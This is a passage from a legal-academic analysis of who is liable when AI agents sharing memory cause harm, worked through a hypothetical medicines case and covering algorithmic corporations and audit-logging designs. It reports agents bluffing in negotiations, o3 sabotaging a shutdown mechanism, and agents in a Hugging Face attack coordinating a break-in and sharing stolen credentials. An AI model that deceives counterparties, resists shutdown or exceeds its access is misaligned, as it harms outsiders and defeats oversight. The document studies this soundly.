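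Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where an agent replaces the user's aim with a different one. Under Yao's rule, the user is then not liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. This rule would be hard to reconcile with California's AB 316, which applies to users of AI as well as developers. Yao cites that law as rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse, but the drift rule comes close to giving users that excuse.

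The medicines case does not involve drift in Yao's sense, because C's agent was trying to store medicines correctly and chose a bad way of doing it. Yao's framework would sensibly direct attention to why the agent could change the temperature without confirmation. But the framework also concerns one person and one AI system. When A's agent writes a note in March and C's agent finds it in May, the two firms may have no shared plan for either agent to depart from.

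In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay reach nearly the opposite conclusion about users. They argue that the more discretion a firm gives an agent, the more of the risk the firm should bear. In their account, intention is a legal tool for allocating responsibility, and courts already attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They propose that courts consider five factors: how independently the system acts, whether it persists with a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

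To test persistence, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a piece of server software while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached a deal and often bluffed, for example by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and did the initial evaluation of the results, with little human guidance.

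These results are useful evidence of foreseeability, since a company that lets an agent negotiate should not be surprised if it bluffs. They are weaker evidence of intention. An agent that keeps trying to build a server is pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, but its persistence does not show whether anybody wanted the harm it caused along the way. The last two factors have even less to do with intention. Being unable to explain what an agent did is no reason to think that someone intended it, and in a hospital both accidents and deliberate acts are dangerous. Both factors are better reasons for requiring more care, or for strict liability, than for finding intention.

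Mukherjee and Chang focus more on the people involved. They would use an agent's goals as evidence of what its developer intended, its predictions as evidence of what the developer could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful the developer was. In their invented example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer had rewarded the agent mainly for collecting data quickly, and the logs contain warnings that copyright infringement was likely. Mukherjee and Chang would place most of the responsibility on the developer and little on a user who knew nothing about the copying.

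This works well when the developer chose the goal and saw the warnings. It is less convincing when a warning was one line among millions and no one had reason to look for it. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known. Courts should be wary of treating that as actual knowledge merely because an agent's log contains the word "warning".

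Attributing intention to software can also give people an excuse. If a court found that A's agent had deliberately deceived C's agent, A might argue that the agent broke the chain of causation, as a criminal outsider would. Gervais and Nay would prevent this by treating the agent's conduct as its principal's. But if that rule applied automatically in criminal law, a shopkeeper could be guilty of fraud because an agent had invented a budget limit overnight. The shopkeeper had not lied to anyone and may not have known that the agent could lie.

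Gervais and Nay see this danger and reject the idea of a guilty machine. For criminal cases they rely mainly on recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A manager may be reckless if they release an agent without safeguards after reading reports that it broke into other companies' systems, whatever one thinks about the agent's intentions. This answers the objection well, but it makes the theory of artificial intention largely unnecessary, because the manager's guilt depends on what the manager knew and decided.

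Mukherjee and Chang also rely on an old rule about innocent agents. A person who sends a child to steal a purse is guilty of the theft, and a person who deliberately uses software to steal would be too. The rule does not apply when no person intended the theft. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the agent's behaviour and the safeguards were sound, Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault, and the victim would bear the loss unless strict liability or insurance covered it. D is not in that position, because a firm that lets agents exchange storage instructions can foresee that some instructions will be wrong.

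## Could a group of agents count as one responsible party?

Partnership and joint enterprise can make one firm liable for what another does, but D still has to find a firm or person at fault. Another approach would treat the agents as a single party with its own money, so D would not have to work out which copy did what. Courts would then need to know how to tell one agent from the next.

### Why agents are hard to count

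*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented story. A homeowner asks an assistant based on Claude to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out some cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of Claude that approved the connection. The eighteen Claudes might have been one agent or eighteen, and the GPT and Qwen systems might have been part of the same agent or separate ones.

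People are easier to count than AI agents because each person has one body for life. A single conversation with a model can move between chips in several data centres. A company can copy an agent's model and instructions with or without its memories, and the copies may then learn different things. Agents built on different companies' models can work together as closely as copies do. Over several months, an agent's model, instructions and memories may all be replaced.

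Merging memories also makes it harder to count agents. If a third instance continues from the combined notes of two others, it could be a continuation of either, both or neither. Observing how instances behave doesn't settle how many agents there are, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### Five ways to count the agents in the medicines case

In the first version of the medicines case, A's agent wrote the wrong note. Suppose this agent was two instances with separate conversations, one reading suppliers' sheets and the other writing notes. B ran one instance. C's first instance filled its working context overnight, so a second took over from a summary and continued the same conversation. M's summariser was one more instance. A and B used one developer's model, while C and M used another's.

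| Responsible unit | Number in the example | What counts as one party with the instance that wrote the note |
|---|---:|---|
| Model | 2 | A's other instance, B's agent and every other copy of that model |
| Instance | 6 | Nothing else |
| Conversation | 5 | Any earlier or later instance in the same conversation |
| Group with shared memory | 1 | Every agent that uses M's store |
| Group with shared goals | Probably 4 | A's other instance |

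Counting all copies of a model as one party makes sense for a flaw that every copy has. But withdrawing the model as a penalty would also hurt B and thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the note. The instance is the easiest unit to match with a log entry, but it will have stopped running long before D sues, and it never owned anything. A conversation can last longer, but A could end it and start another.

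Grouping by shared memory would suit D because it produces a single party, but that party would include even an agent that only stored delivery times. Grouping by goals would exclude that agent, but logs don't record goals. Counting four parties requires assuming that all of a firm's instances pursue the same goal and that different firms' instances pursue different goals.

### Thin and thick identity

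Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. Thin identity connects an AI system's act to the human behind it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. In D's case, it would connect the note to A and the people who run A. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves.

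They consider thin identity necessary but not enough. The human may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and even a careful owner cannot supervise every decision, since the point of using an agent is to avoid having to. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. An AI agent also makes decisions that no human foresaw, so they want the law to act on the agent too.

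To explain why this requires the right count, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, or give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. In this case the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both, because the right count depends on whose goals the penalty would frustrate.

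The same reasoning applies to A's two instances. If neither has a preference about which of them completes A's task, deleting one achieves little, because the other will continue the task.

Arbel and colleagues see signs that some AI models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that already resisted shutdown became more resistant when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This evidence is weak because the models may have reacted to the words "never run again" and not to the lack of other copies.

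### A corporation run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would sort agents without anyone having to read their goals, which nobody can do reliably. AI agents would run an "algorithmic corporation", and its human owners would be named on record. The corporation could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Ordinary companies already survive the departure of every employee, and they can owe damages even if nobody finds out which employee was at fault.

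The corporation would act through digital certificates. At the start, an AI manager would receive a secret key that allowed it to do anything the corporation may do. It could then issue narrower permissions, for example letting one copy inspect a network's settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry would list the corporation and the public keys that let a bank check a certificate within milliseconds, much as a browser checks a website. Any act with a valid certificate would count as the corporation's own, so the corporation could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its role.

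Some firms would adopt this corporate form voluntarily, because banks and customers prefer to deal with a party they can sue. Voluntary adoption doesn't protect people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. D. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to work through a registered corporation, and require businesses to check their certificates. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

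Their boldest claim is that these corporations would become coherent agents on their own. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve its goals, and the corporation would own those resources. If the manager gave full control to an agent with different goals, that agent could spend the corporation's resources on those goals or lose them in a lawsuit. So the manager would share broad powers only with agents it was confident had the same goals.

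In one example, one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key. It might let the other copy research car services to the airport, and give it more authority as trust grows. Managers will sometimes misjudge other agents, but a corporation whose agents work against one another will run out of money and disappear, so the corporations that survive should tend to be coherent.

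### Does a shared memory mean a shared goal?

No algorithmic corporation exists yet, so this is a prediction, and what we know about shared memory gives some reason to doubt it. Agents can use the same notes for quite different purposes, as they did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. In the public version of M's memory, neither A nor B gains from the other's success.

The message board in the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of a common goal, because agents assigned work to one another. But at least one agent refused to take part in the break-in, and treating everyone on the board as one party would wrongly punish that agent along with the attackers. The agents also posted stolen credentials for anyone on the board to use, whereas Arbel and colleagues expect agents to share cautiously. However, those agents had no property to lose, so the attack is not a fair test of the proposal.

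Researchers could test for shared goals more directly by telling A's agent in some trials that a wrong note would make it lose computing time, and in others that only B's agent would lose computing time. If both warnings made A's agent check its notes more carefully than it did without a warning, that would be some evidence that the two agents share a goal. If only the first warning did, that would be a good reason to count them separately.

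Under the proposal, an agent belongs to a corporation by holding one of its permissions, so membership does not depend on shared memory. Arbel and colleagues accept that lower-ranking agents may not share the corporation's goals and may work in return for some of its resources. In that case, the corporation is mainly a group with a common budget, and only the agents in charge need to have the same goals.

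Market selection could also favour corporations that do more harm. Suppose careful checking costs $30,000 a year and prevents $60,000 of damage to outsiders. If victims can prove claims for only a third of that damage, a corporation that skips the checks pays $20,000 in claims and comes out $10,000 ahead. With that advantage, a perfectly coherent corporation can outlast a more careful competitor.

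A certificate would prove to D which corporation signed a note, but not which of two notes C's agent used. If M's summariser signed a merged entry, D would know whom to sue for the final sentence but not where the figure came from. D would avoid these problems if A, B and C put all their agents into one corporation, but separate firms would have little reason to do that.

### What if the corporation has no money?

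At present, D can sue A and, if it wins, collect from everything A owns. If A moved its agent into an algorithmic corporation that held $10,000, D could recover at most $10,000 of its $120,000 from that corporation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested, partly because it would encourage firms to set up algorithmic corporations.

They argue that existing law already deals with many abuses. Courts can make the owners pay if they gave the corporation too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners would also stay liable for their own carelessness, so D could still sue A for setting up its agent badly. If these rules proved too weak, legislators could expand them or remove the limit on liability.

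But the rule on too little capital can be hard to use. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had allegedly divided his business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the low insurance was not enough to make him personally liable. A company could similarly divide its agents among many small corporations. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each corporation to discourage this, but that works only if the law requires a substantial sum.

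Compulsory insurance would protect D better. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests another solution, requiring an agent to deposit a bond before it takes on high-consequence tasks. The money could go to the victim if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent. To protect D, the bond would have to cover the damage an agent could do to outsiders, which may be far more than the value of its task.

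### Can a penalty deter software?

Arbel and colleagues argue that deterrence does not require feelings. A fine deters people partly because they dislike losing money, but an AI agent that changes its method when a tool becomes too slow or expensive should also change it when breaking the law makes its goal harder to reach. They have built an online simulation that shows how language models respond to changes in legal incentives.

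This is plausible when an agent compares the gains from breaking the law with the likely penalty. It is less convincing for A's note, because the agent didn't weigh whether to leave out the word "tablet" and may not have known that it mattered. A penalty could help only by leading the corporation to spend more on checks.

The instance that wrote the note may also have stopped running months before a court orders any payment. The corporation would still exist and its later managers would have less money, but an agent whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to care about that. Arbel and colleagues expect selection and training to favour agents that care about their corporation's future. Without evidence that this happens, it is safer to assume that a fine mainly influences the human owner, whom a court can reach with thin identity alone and who can replace the model or change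 its instructions.

Others worry about giving AI property at all. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. An agent might also behave well until it was powerful enough to ignore the law. Arbel and colleagues answer that the corporation would keep its wealth where courts could find and seize it, and that a legal way to grow richer would make crime less attractive. If such corporations came to own much of the economy, governments could tax them or exclude them from critical sectors. These replies depend on courts and governments remaining stronger than the corporations, which the critics doubt.

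### When is a group an agent?

Before AI agents were common, philosophers were already debating whether groups can be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them fairly consistently. A company can meet this test, unlike a crowd waiting for a bus.

A group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three agents are to approve a storage note only if its source covers the right drug and is up to date. The first agent thinks the source meets both conditions. The second thinks it covers the right drug but is out of date, and the third thinks it is up to date but covers the wrong drug. If the group votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the group approves the note, although two of the three agents would have rejected it. List and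 Pettit concluded from cases like this that a group's attitudes are not just a tally of its members' attitudes.

List and Pettit also require a responsible group to face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes. M's store doesn't meet these conditions, since it can hold both "20°C" and "5°C" for the same injection until some other process settles the conflict. A team of agents with a manager, a budget and a way to resolve disagreements would come much closer. Arbel and colleagues require less of their corporation, only that it change its behaviour when it stands to lose resources.

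Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use List and Pettit's theory to describe how a large number of limited AI agents might together become as capable as a general human-level AI. They distinguish group agents, such as a fully automated firm, from agents that merely interact in a market. The users of M's public memory look more like agents in a market.

Tomašev and colleagues cite corporate law as a precedent because, they say, it assigns liability to the firm, as a group agent, rather than to individual employees. They conclude that similar structures could work for groups of AI agents. But an employee who injures somebody is usually personally liable too, as the Walmart example assumes. Companies also exist because people register them, and courts don't normally treat a group as a company just because it is well coordinated. Besides relying on group agency, Tomašev and colleagues would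 give every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent identifier tied to its legal owner.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to hold each autonomous agent responsible for its own choices and its owner ultimately responsible for the agent. On this view, whoever receives information is responsible for deciding whether to accept it, so C's agent would be responsible for following the note, and C for its agent. This fits D's strong claim against C but lets A off too easily, whereas negligence law can hold both A and C liable.

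### What happened to Argentina's proposal?

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes the main rules. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter, put "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused.

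The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib thought the Argentine bill was open to this objection because it had no registry of keys and did not require companies to disclose their real owners. A victim might never find out which company's agents had caused the harm.

Argentina's bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). In requiring them, it was less radical than PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) suggested, and stricter than the proposal for algorithmic corporations.

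In August, after criticism in the Senate, the government decided to require a human or legal person to take responsibility for each automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that this would rule out companies with no human participation. But if the responsible party can be another company, a victim could still have a claim against a firm that has no money. The measure was still a bill on 2 October (Abel, *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, 2026), and there appears to be no report of a vote since.

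## What must be logged to trace harm through shared memory?

D needs evidence of how the wrong temperature reached C's agent, whether it sues A for negligence or sues a corporation run by agents. To support D's claim, a log has to cover five kinds of event: an agent writes to the memory, reads from it, merges entries, hands work to another agent, or acts on something outside, such as a cold store.

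### What each record should contain

Every record should have six fields. Three identify who acted: the instance, its principal and the exact model version. The other three are the source of the information, the time, and the authority for the act, such as C's permission for its agent to change temperatures. Each kind of event also needs some details of its own.

| Event | What else to record | What D could learn from it |
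|---|---|---|
| Write | The exact text, who may read it, and any entry it replaces | Whether A's agent wrote the wrong figure or copied it from a supplier |
| Read | The search, and every entry returned, with its version | Which notes reached C's agent |
| Merge | All the inputs, the summariser's instructions and the output | Whether the error came from an entry or from M's summariser |
| Handover | The instructions given and the results returned | Whether a condition such as "tablets only" got lost on the way |
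| Action | The command, the tool's reply and any human approval | When the temperature changed and whether anyone at C agreed to it |

In the second version of the medicines case, where there are two careless notes, D lacks the record of reads. Even that record might not settle the question. If the search returned both notes, both were in the agent's working context, and D would need an expert to test which one made the difference.

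MemClaw, the commercial memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested, ignores the name an agent gives for itself and uses the identity attached to its access key, so A's agent can't easily write under B's name. But an agent with enough authority can transfer an entry to another agent. The transfer changes the field that otherwise identifies the writer, so an investigator would need a separate record of the original writer. The service also accepts at most ten writes per second from each customer, and in early test runs some chains of entries broke off because it had rejected a write. A log should therefore also include failed writes. If B tried to correct the temperature and M's system rejected the correction, a record of that would help B's defence and D's case against M.

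Srinivasan, in a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, wants regulators to require a record of every handover between agents. Each record would state which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. This rule works when one agent delegates a task to another. In the medicines case, A's agent never handed anything to C's agent, so a firm could comply fully with the rule and still have no record of how the note reached C's agent.

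*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) makes a more demanding proposal, specifying six groups of information for each automated decision, including the context, the logic, the thresholds and any human override. Solozobov estimates that a system following fixed rules can supply five of the six groups by design, while a system of AI agents can supply none, because the decision and the evidence are scattered among the agents. This estimate is based on analysis rather than an experiment, and it looks too pessimistic for agents within one company, since the investigators at OpenAI could attribute 99 of 100 messages to an agent. It is more accurate when A, B, C and M each hold part of the record.

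### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Engineers have good methods for showing that nobody has changed a log. One is a digital signature. A's agent signs its note with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The signature doesn't show that the temperature in the note is right, or that nobody stole the key.

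A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing "20°C" to "5°C" produces a different hash. In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if M edits entry 42, the hash stored in entry 43 no longer matches. M could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change, so a well-designed system regularly publishes the latest hash somewhere outside M's control.

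Sequence numbers deal with deletion. If M's log goes from entry 42 to entry 44, everyone can see that an entry is missing.

But these methods protect only what entered the log. If M's system records writes but not reads, D won't find out which note C's agent used, even if the log is correctly signed, chained and numbered. A dishonest operator could also discard a record before numbering it. Deleting the last ten entries leaves no gap in the numbering, so it would go unnoticed unless M had already published a hash that covered them. Sardianos and colleagues therefore promise completeness only for the channels that a system monitors. If A's and C's agents exchanged notes through another channel, the log would show nothing unusual.

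### The HANSARD proposal

HANSARD, a design by Sardianos and colleagues, addresses the problem that agents suspected of causing harm also produce the record of what happened. It puts recording programs, called witnesses, between the agents and the rest of the system. The witnesses record an event whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates work. Each witness numbers its entries, links each one to the one before, and keeps its signing key in a protected part of the computer that the agents can't reach.

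Reading from memory is not one of the five capture points. A witness could still record a read when C's agent uses a search tool, or when the retrieved note enters the model's working context. Because D's case depends so much on reads, a standard based on HANSARD ought to list them explicitly.

The witnesses also label each piece of text with its source, and the agents cannot change the labels. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is recorded as something to investigate, not as proof of a cause. The design can raise alarms while the agents are running, such as when an agent saves an unchecked claim from an untrusted source. M could then quarantine the note before C's agent found it. How sensitive the alarms should be is an open question, and too many would overwhelm the staff.

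Before the system starts work, the deployer signs and publishes a profile that lists the monitored channels, the known unmonitored ones and how long it will keep the records. The profile determines a readiness level. L0 has no protected recording. L1 requires witnesses on listed channels and enough saved information to rerun events. L2 adds standing commitments from separate organisations to corroborate one another's logs.

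The readiness level limits how strong the evidence can become, and the strength of the evidence limits what an investigator may claim:

- E0 is a plausible story based on an ordinary log. It can suggest a hypothesis but doesn't count as evidence.
- E1 is a protected log from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps. It supports a description of what the system recorded.
- E2 adds reruns in which investigators remove an event and see whether the harm still occurs. It supports a claim about causation.
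- E3 adds confirmation from independent witnesses in other organisations. Only then may an investigator name a responsible principal.

L0 allows at most E0, L1 allows at most E2, and E3 requires L2. A more thorough investigation after the accident cannot replace evidence that nobody arranged to collect.

Suppose M had installed witnesses but A and C had not. An investigator could report that M's log records the note under A's account, and might be able to show by reruns that the note made C's agent choose 20°C. The investigator could not name A until someone else's records confirmed M's. This protects A if M's log is false or mistaken, which is a real danger because M may also be a defendant. But it is stricter than civil law, under which a judge who has M's log and an honest witness from A's staff could easily find it more likely than not that A wrote the note. Courts need not use these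 tiers, and D should resist any suggestion that evidence below E3 cannot identify a defendant.

Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system", and they have not tested it as a whole. Reruns may be impossible if a model's developer changes the model without telling anyone. It is also unclear how the witnesses would handle channels nobody planned. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used a software package service as their message board. A witness that recorded only the official message channel would have missed those messages, but one that recorded tool calls would probably have caught the commands that posted them.

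### What current protocols record

Agents from different companies often connect through shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to link models with tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other. According to Sardianos and colleagues, MCP has no built-in audit function, and A2A provides only an identifier for matching related messages. That identifier would help to follow a single task from agent to agent, but it would do little to help D trace the harm if A's agent wrote its note during one task in March and C's agent found it during another in September.

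OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. This makes it easier to combine logs from several firms. However, engineers who monitor software often keep only a sample of records to save money. A sample is fine for finding out why a system is slow, but it may omit the record of the particular read that D needs.

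Srinivasan considers identity the missing foundation, since even a perfect log can't connect an act to a company if nobody knows whose agent acted. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that made identity and authentication a research priority. NIST has also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. The paper imposes no duty on M, but a later standard could help D show what a reasonable memory operator would have recorded.

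*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity among the gaps. It notes that the available safeguards depend on how much governance the agents' owners share. If A, B and C run the memory together, they can write logging rules into their agreement. In a public memory, M can set rules through its terms of use but cannot control what A records on its own computers.

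### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The Act lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no general format, and warns that firms may struggle to prove months later that nobody modified a log.

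None of these rules apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules generally won't cover a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management.

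These rules would probably not help D, even in 2028. Storing medicines is not one of the listed uses, and C's agent may not be part of a regulated product. If the cold store counts as machinery, the amending law removes it from the direct scope of Article 12, and the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. C would therefore have to keep its own agent's log, but not M's record of the search if M alone controlled it.

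The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten if someone has died and two for the most disruptive or widespread incidents. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This would stop a firm from wiping an agent's memory after an accident before reporting it.

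Sources give different dates for this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* says it took effect on 2 August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says it will apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The best explanation is that Article 73 is formally in force, but the rules deciding which systems count as high-risk are not yet in force. If so, the later dates matter in practice.

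Reporting has a lower threshold than liability, so A could have to report an incident without being liable for it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect causal link as enough to require a report.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act but warns that similar future incidents may not be.

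### Six months of logs and years of litigation

Six months is much shorter than the time a claimant has to sue. In England, D would normally have six years to bring a negligence claim for damage to its property, and three in California. A patient who sues under the new EU product liability directive has three years from the time they know about the damage, the defect and the manufacturer.

The logs could even disappear before the harm happens. Suppose A's agent writes the note on 10 March and A deletes its logs six months later, on 10 September. If C's agent finds the note on 20 September, the record of how A's agent arrived at 20°C no longer exists when the medicines spoil. A better rule would be to keep an entry's history for as long as agents can read the entry, and for some years afterwards.

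The Act has a similar mismatch. The EU's AI Office has up to five years after an infringement to fine a company it supervises. It can order the company to keep data, but that helps only if the data still exists when the order arrives. Information that the AI Office collects with its new investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the Act, so D could read a published decision but could not count on getting the underlying logs.

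### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether firms could run their design at full scale, since recording slows the agents and reruns take computing power. Storage need not cost much. If M handles a million reads a day and each record takes two kilobytes, a year of records takes about 730 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Saving the agent's whole working context each time, at perhaps 400 kilobytes, would take about 146 terabytes a year. M can avoid most of that storage by recording which version of each entry it returned, provided it also keeps the old versions.

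Firms don't need to log every entry in the same detail. Solozobov distinguishes minimal, intermediate and full records. M could keep full records for entries that may control equipment or affect health, and minimal ones for delivery times. But M might misjudge which entries are dangerous.

Keeping records longer creates privacy problems because agents' notes can contain names, illnesses or customers' addresses. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data needed for legal claims. A firm can hardly rely on that exception to keep everything forever in case somebody sues.

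One compromise is to delete the text but keep its hash. If A still has a copy of the note, anyone can check whether it matches the hash in M's log. If every copy is gone, the hash shows only that some note existed. If the note is short, the program also needs to add a random number to it before calculating the hash. Otherwise an outsider could try "store at 1°C", "store at 2°C" and so on until a hash matched.

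Hashes also help protect trade secrets. In HANSARD, each organisation regularly publishes a single hash that summarises all its recent log entries, and reveals the content only when the law requires it. M can then show a court one entry and prove that it belonged to the log without revealing the others. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. This makes it harder for M to refuse disclosure by arguing that it would expose other customers' secrets, although M could still object that the entry itself, or its method of ranking search results, is confidential.

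### Which records each rule requires

| Liability rule | Records that D needs | Records that could clear a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Who wrote the note, its source, who read it, and any earlier warnings | Checks the firm made, or proof that C's agent never received the note |
| Product liability | The software version, its settings and evidence of a repeated fault | Tests showing that this version worked as it should |
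| Alternative liability | Every wrong note that C's agent could have used, and how each writer was careless | The search results, permissions and times |
| Market-share or commingled-product liability | All the inputs to the summary, and each firm's share of the risk | The firm's original entries, if they were correct |
| Liability for increasing a risk | The wrong notes available at the time, and how similar their risks were | Proof that a note added no risk |
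| Joint enterprise | Contracts, voting rights and shared profits | An agreement that left each firm in sole control of its own work |
| Knowingly helping a wrong | What the firm's staff knew, and what they did to help | Evidence that nobody knew the essential facts |
| Liability of an agent-run corporation | A valid certificate and the public register | Proof that the certificate was false or had expired |

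A negligence claim against A may succeed with one authentic record of A's note and another showing that the note was read. A complete log matters most for alternative liability, because a single missing note from a third firm could defeat the claim. Agent logs matter least for joint enterprise, because D might prove that A, B and C ran a business together with a contract all three signed. D would still need evidence that one of them was at fault and caused the loss.

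### What should happen when records are missing?

Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, meaning that the court assumes the missing evidence would have harmed the party that withheld or destroyed it.

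American federal courts may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party lost them with the intention of keeping them from the other side. If M's system automatically deletes searches after 30 days and nobody expected a lawsuit, the jury would get no such instruction. M is at even less risk if it never recorded the searches, so it has a reason not to log them.

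Even if a court drew the inference, it would count only against M and would not help D show whether A's note or B's caused the loss.

Shifting the burden of proof would be stronger than an adverse inference. If M failed to keep records the law required, M would have to disprove D's claims about its conduct wherever those records should have settled them. Suppose M was careless and its logs would show it. With the logs, D has a 90% chance of winning $120,000, so M can expect to pay $108,000. Without them, D's chance is 30% and M's expected payment is $36,000, so losing the logs saves M $72,000. If an adverse inference raised D's chance to 60%, M would still save $36,000. If a shifted burden raised it to 95%, M would be $6,000 worse off without the logs.

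A careful firm has good reason to keep logs under any of these rules, because they would help to clear it. Shifting the burden mainly changes the incentives of a firm that suspects its records would look bad. The shift could also make a careful start-up pay $120,000 because a disk failed, or lead firms to keep personal data for decades. The law could reduce both dangers by listing the required fields, setting a fixed retention period and excusing firms for lost logs when they could not reasonably have prevented the loss.

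HANSARD's published profile would help a court distinguish records that M promised to keep and lost from records it never promised to keep. But if M faced consequences only for broken promises, its safest choice would be to promise nothing. The law or M's insurer would first have to set a minimum for the records M must keep.

Srinivasan suggests a presumption that would apply whether or not records are missing. When an agent brings in other companies' agents without a human choosing them, the developer of the orchestrating agent (the one that assigns the work) could bear primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. Srinivasan offers this as one option alongside joint and several liability and liability in proportion to fault. The presumption would give the victim an obvious defendant. It would also give the developer a strong reason to build logging into its product, since good records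 would be the easiest way to rebut the presumption.

The medicines case, though, has no orchestrator. A's agent left a note and C's agent found it, but neither assigned work to the other. A court could stretch the term "orchestrator" to cover C's agent because it made the final decision, but that agent's developer may have no access to the logs, which C and M hold. The presumption could also lead developers to avoid liability for delegated tasks by having their agents leave requests in shared memory for other agents to pick up, which would make responsibility harder to trace.

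## Can an audit calculate each party's responsibility?

In the fourth version of the medicines case, C's agent read wrong notes from both A and B, and either note alone was enough to spoil the medicines. Complete records would not solve D's problem in this version. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed formal measures of responsibility for such cases, and two designs for auditing groups of agents, HANSARD and Audita, would calculate some of these measures.

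### Three tests for a cause

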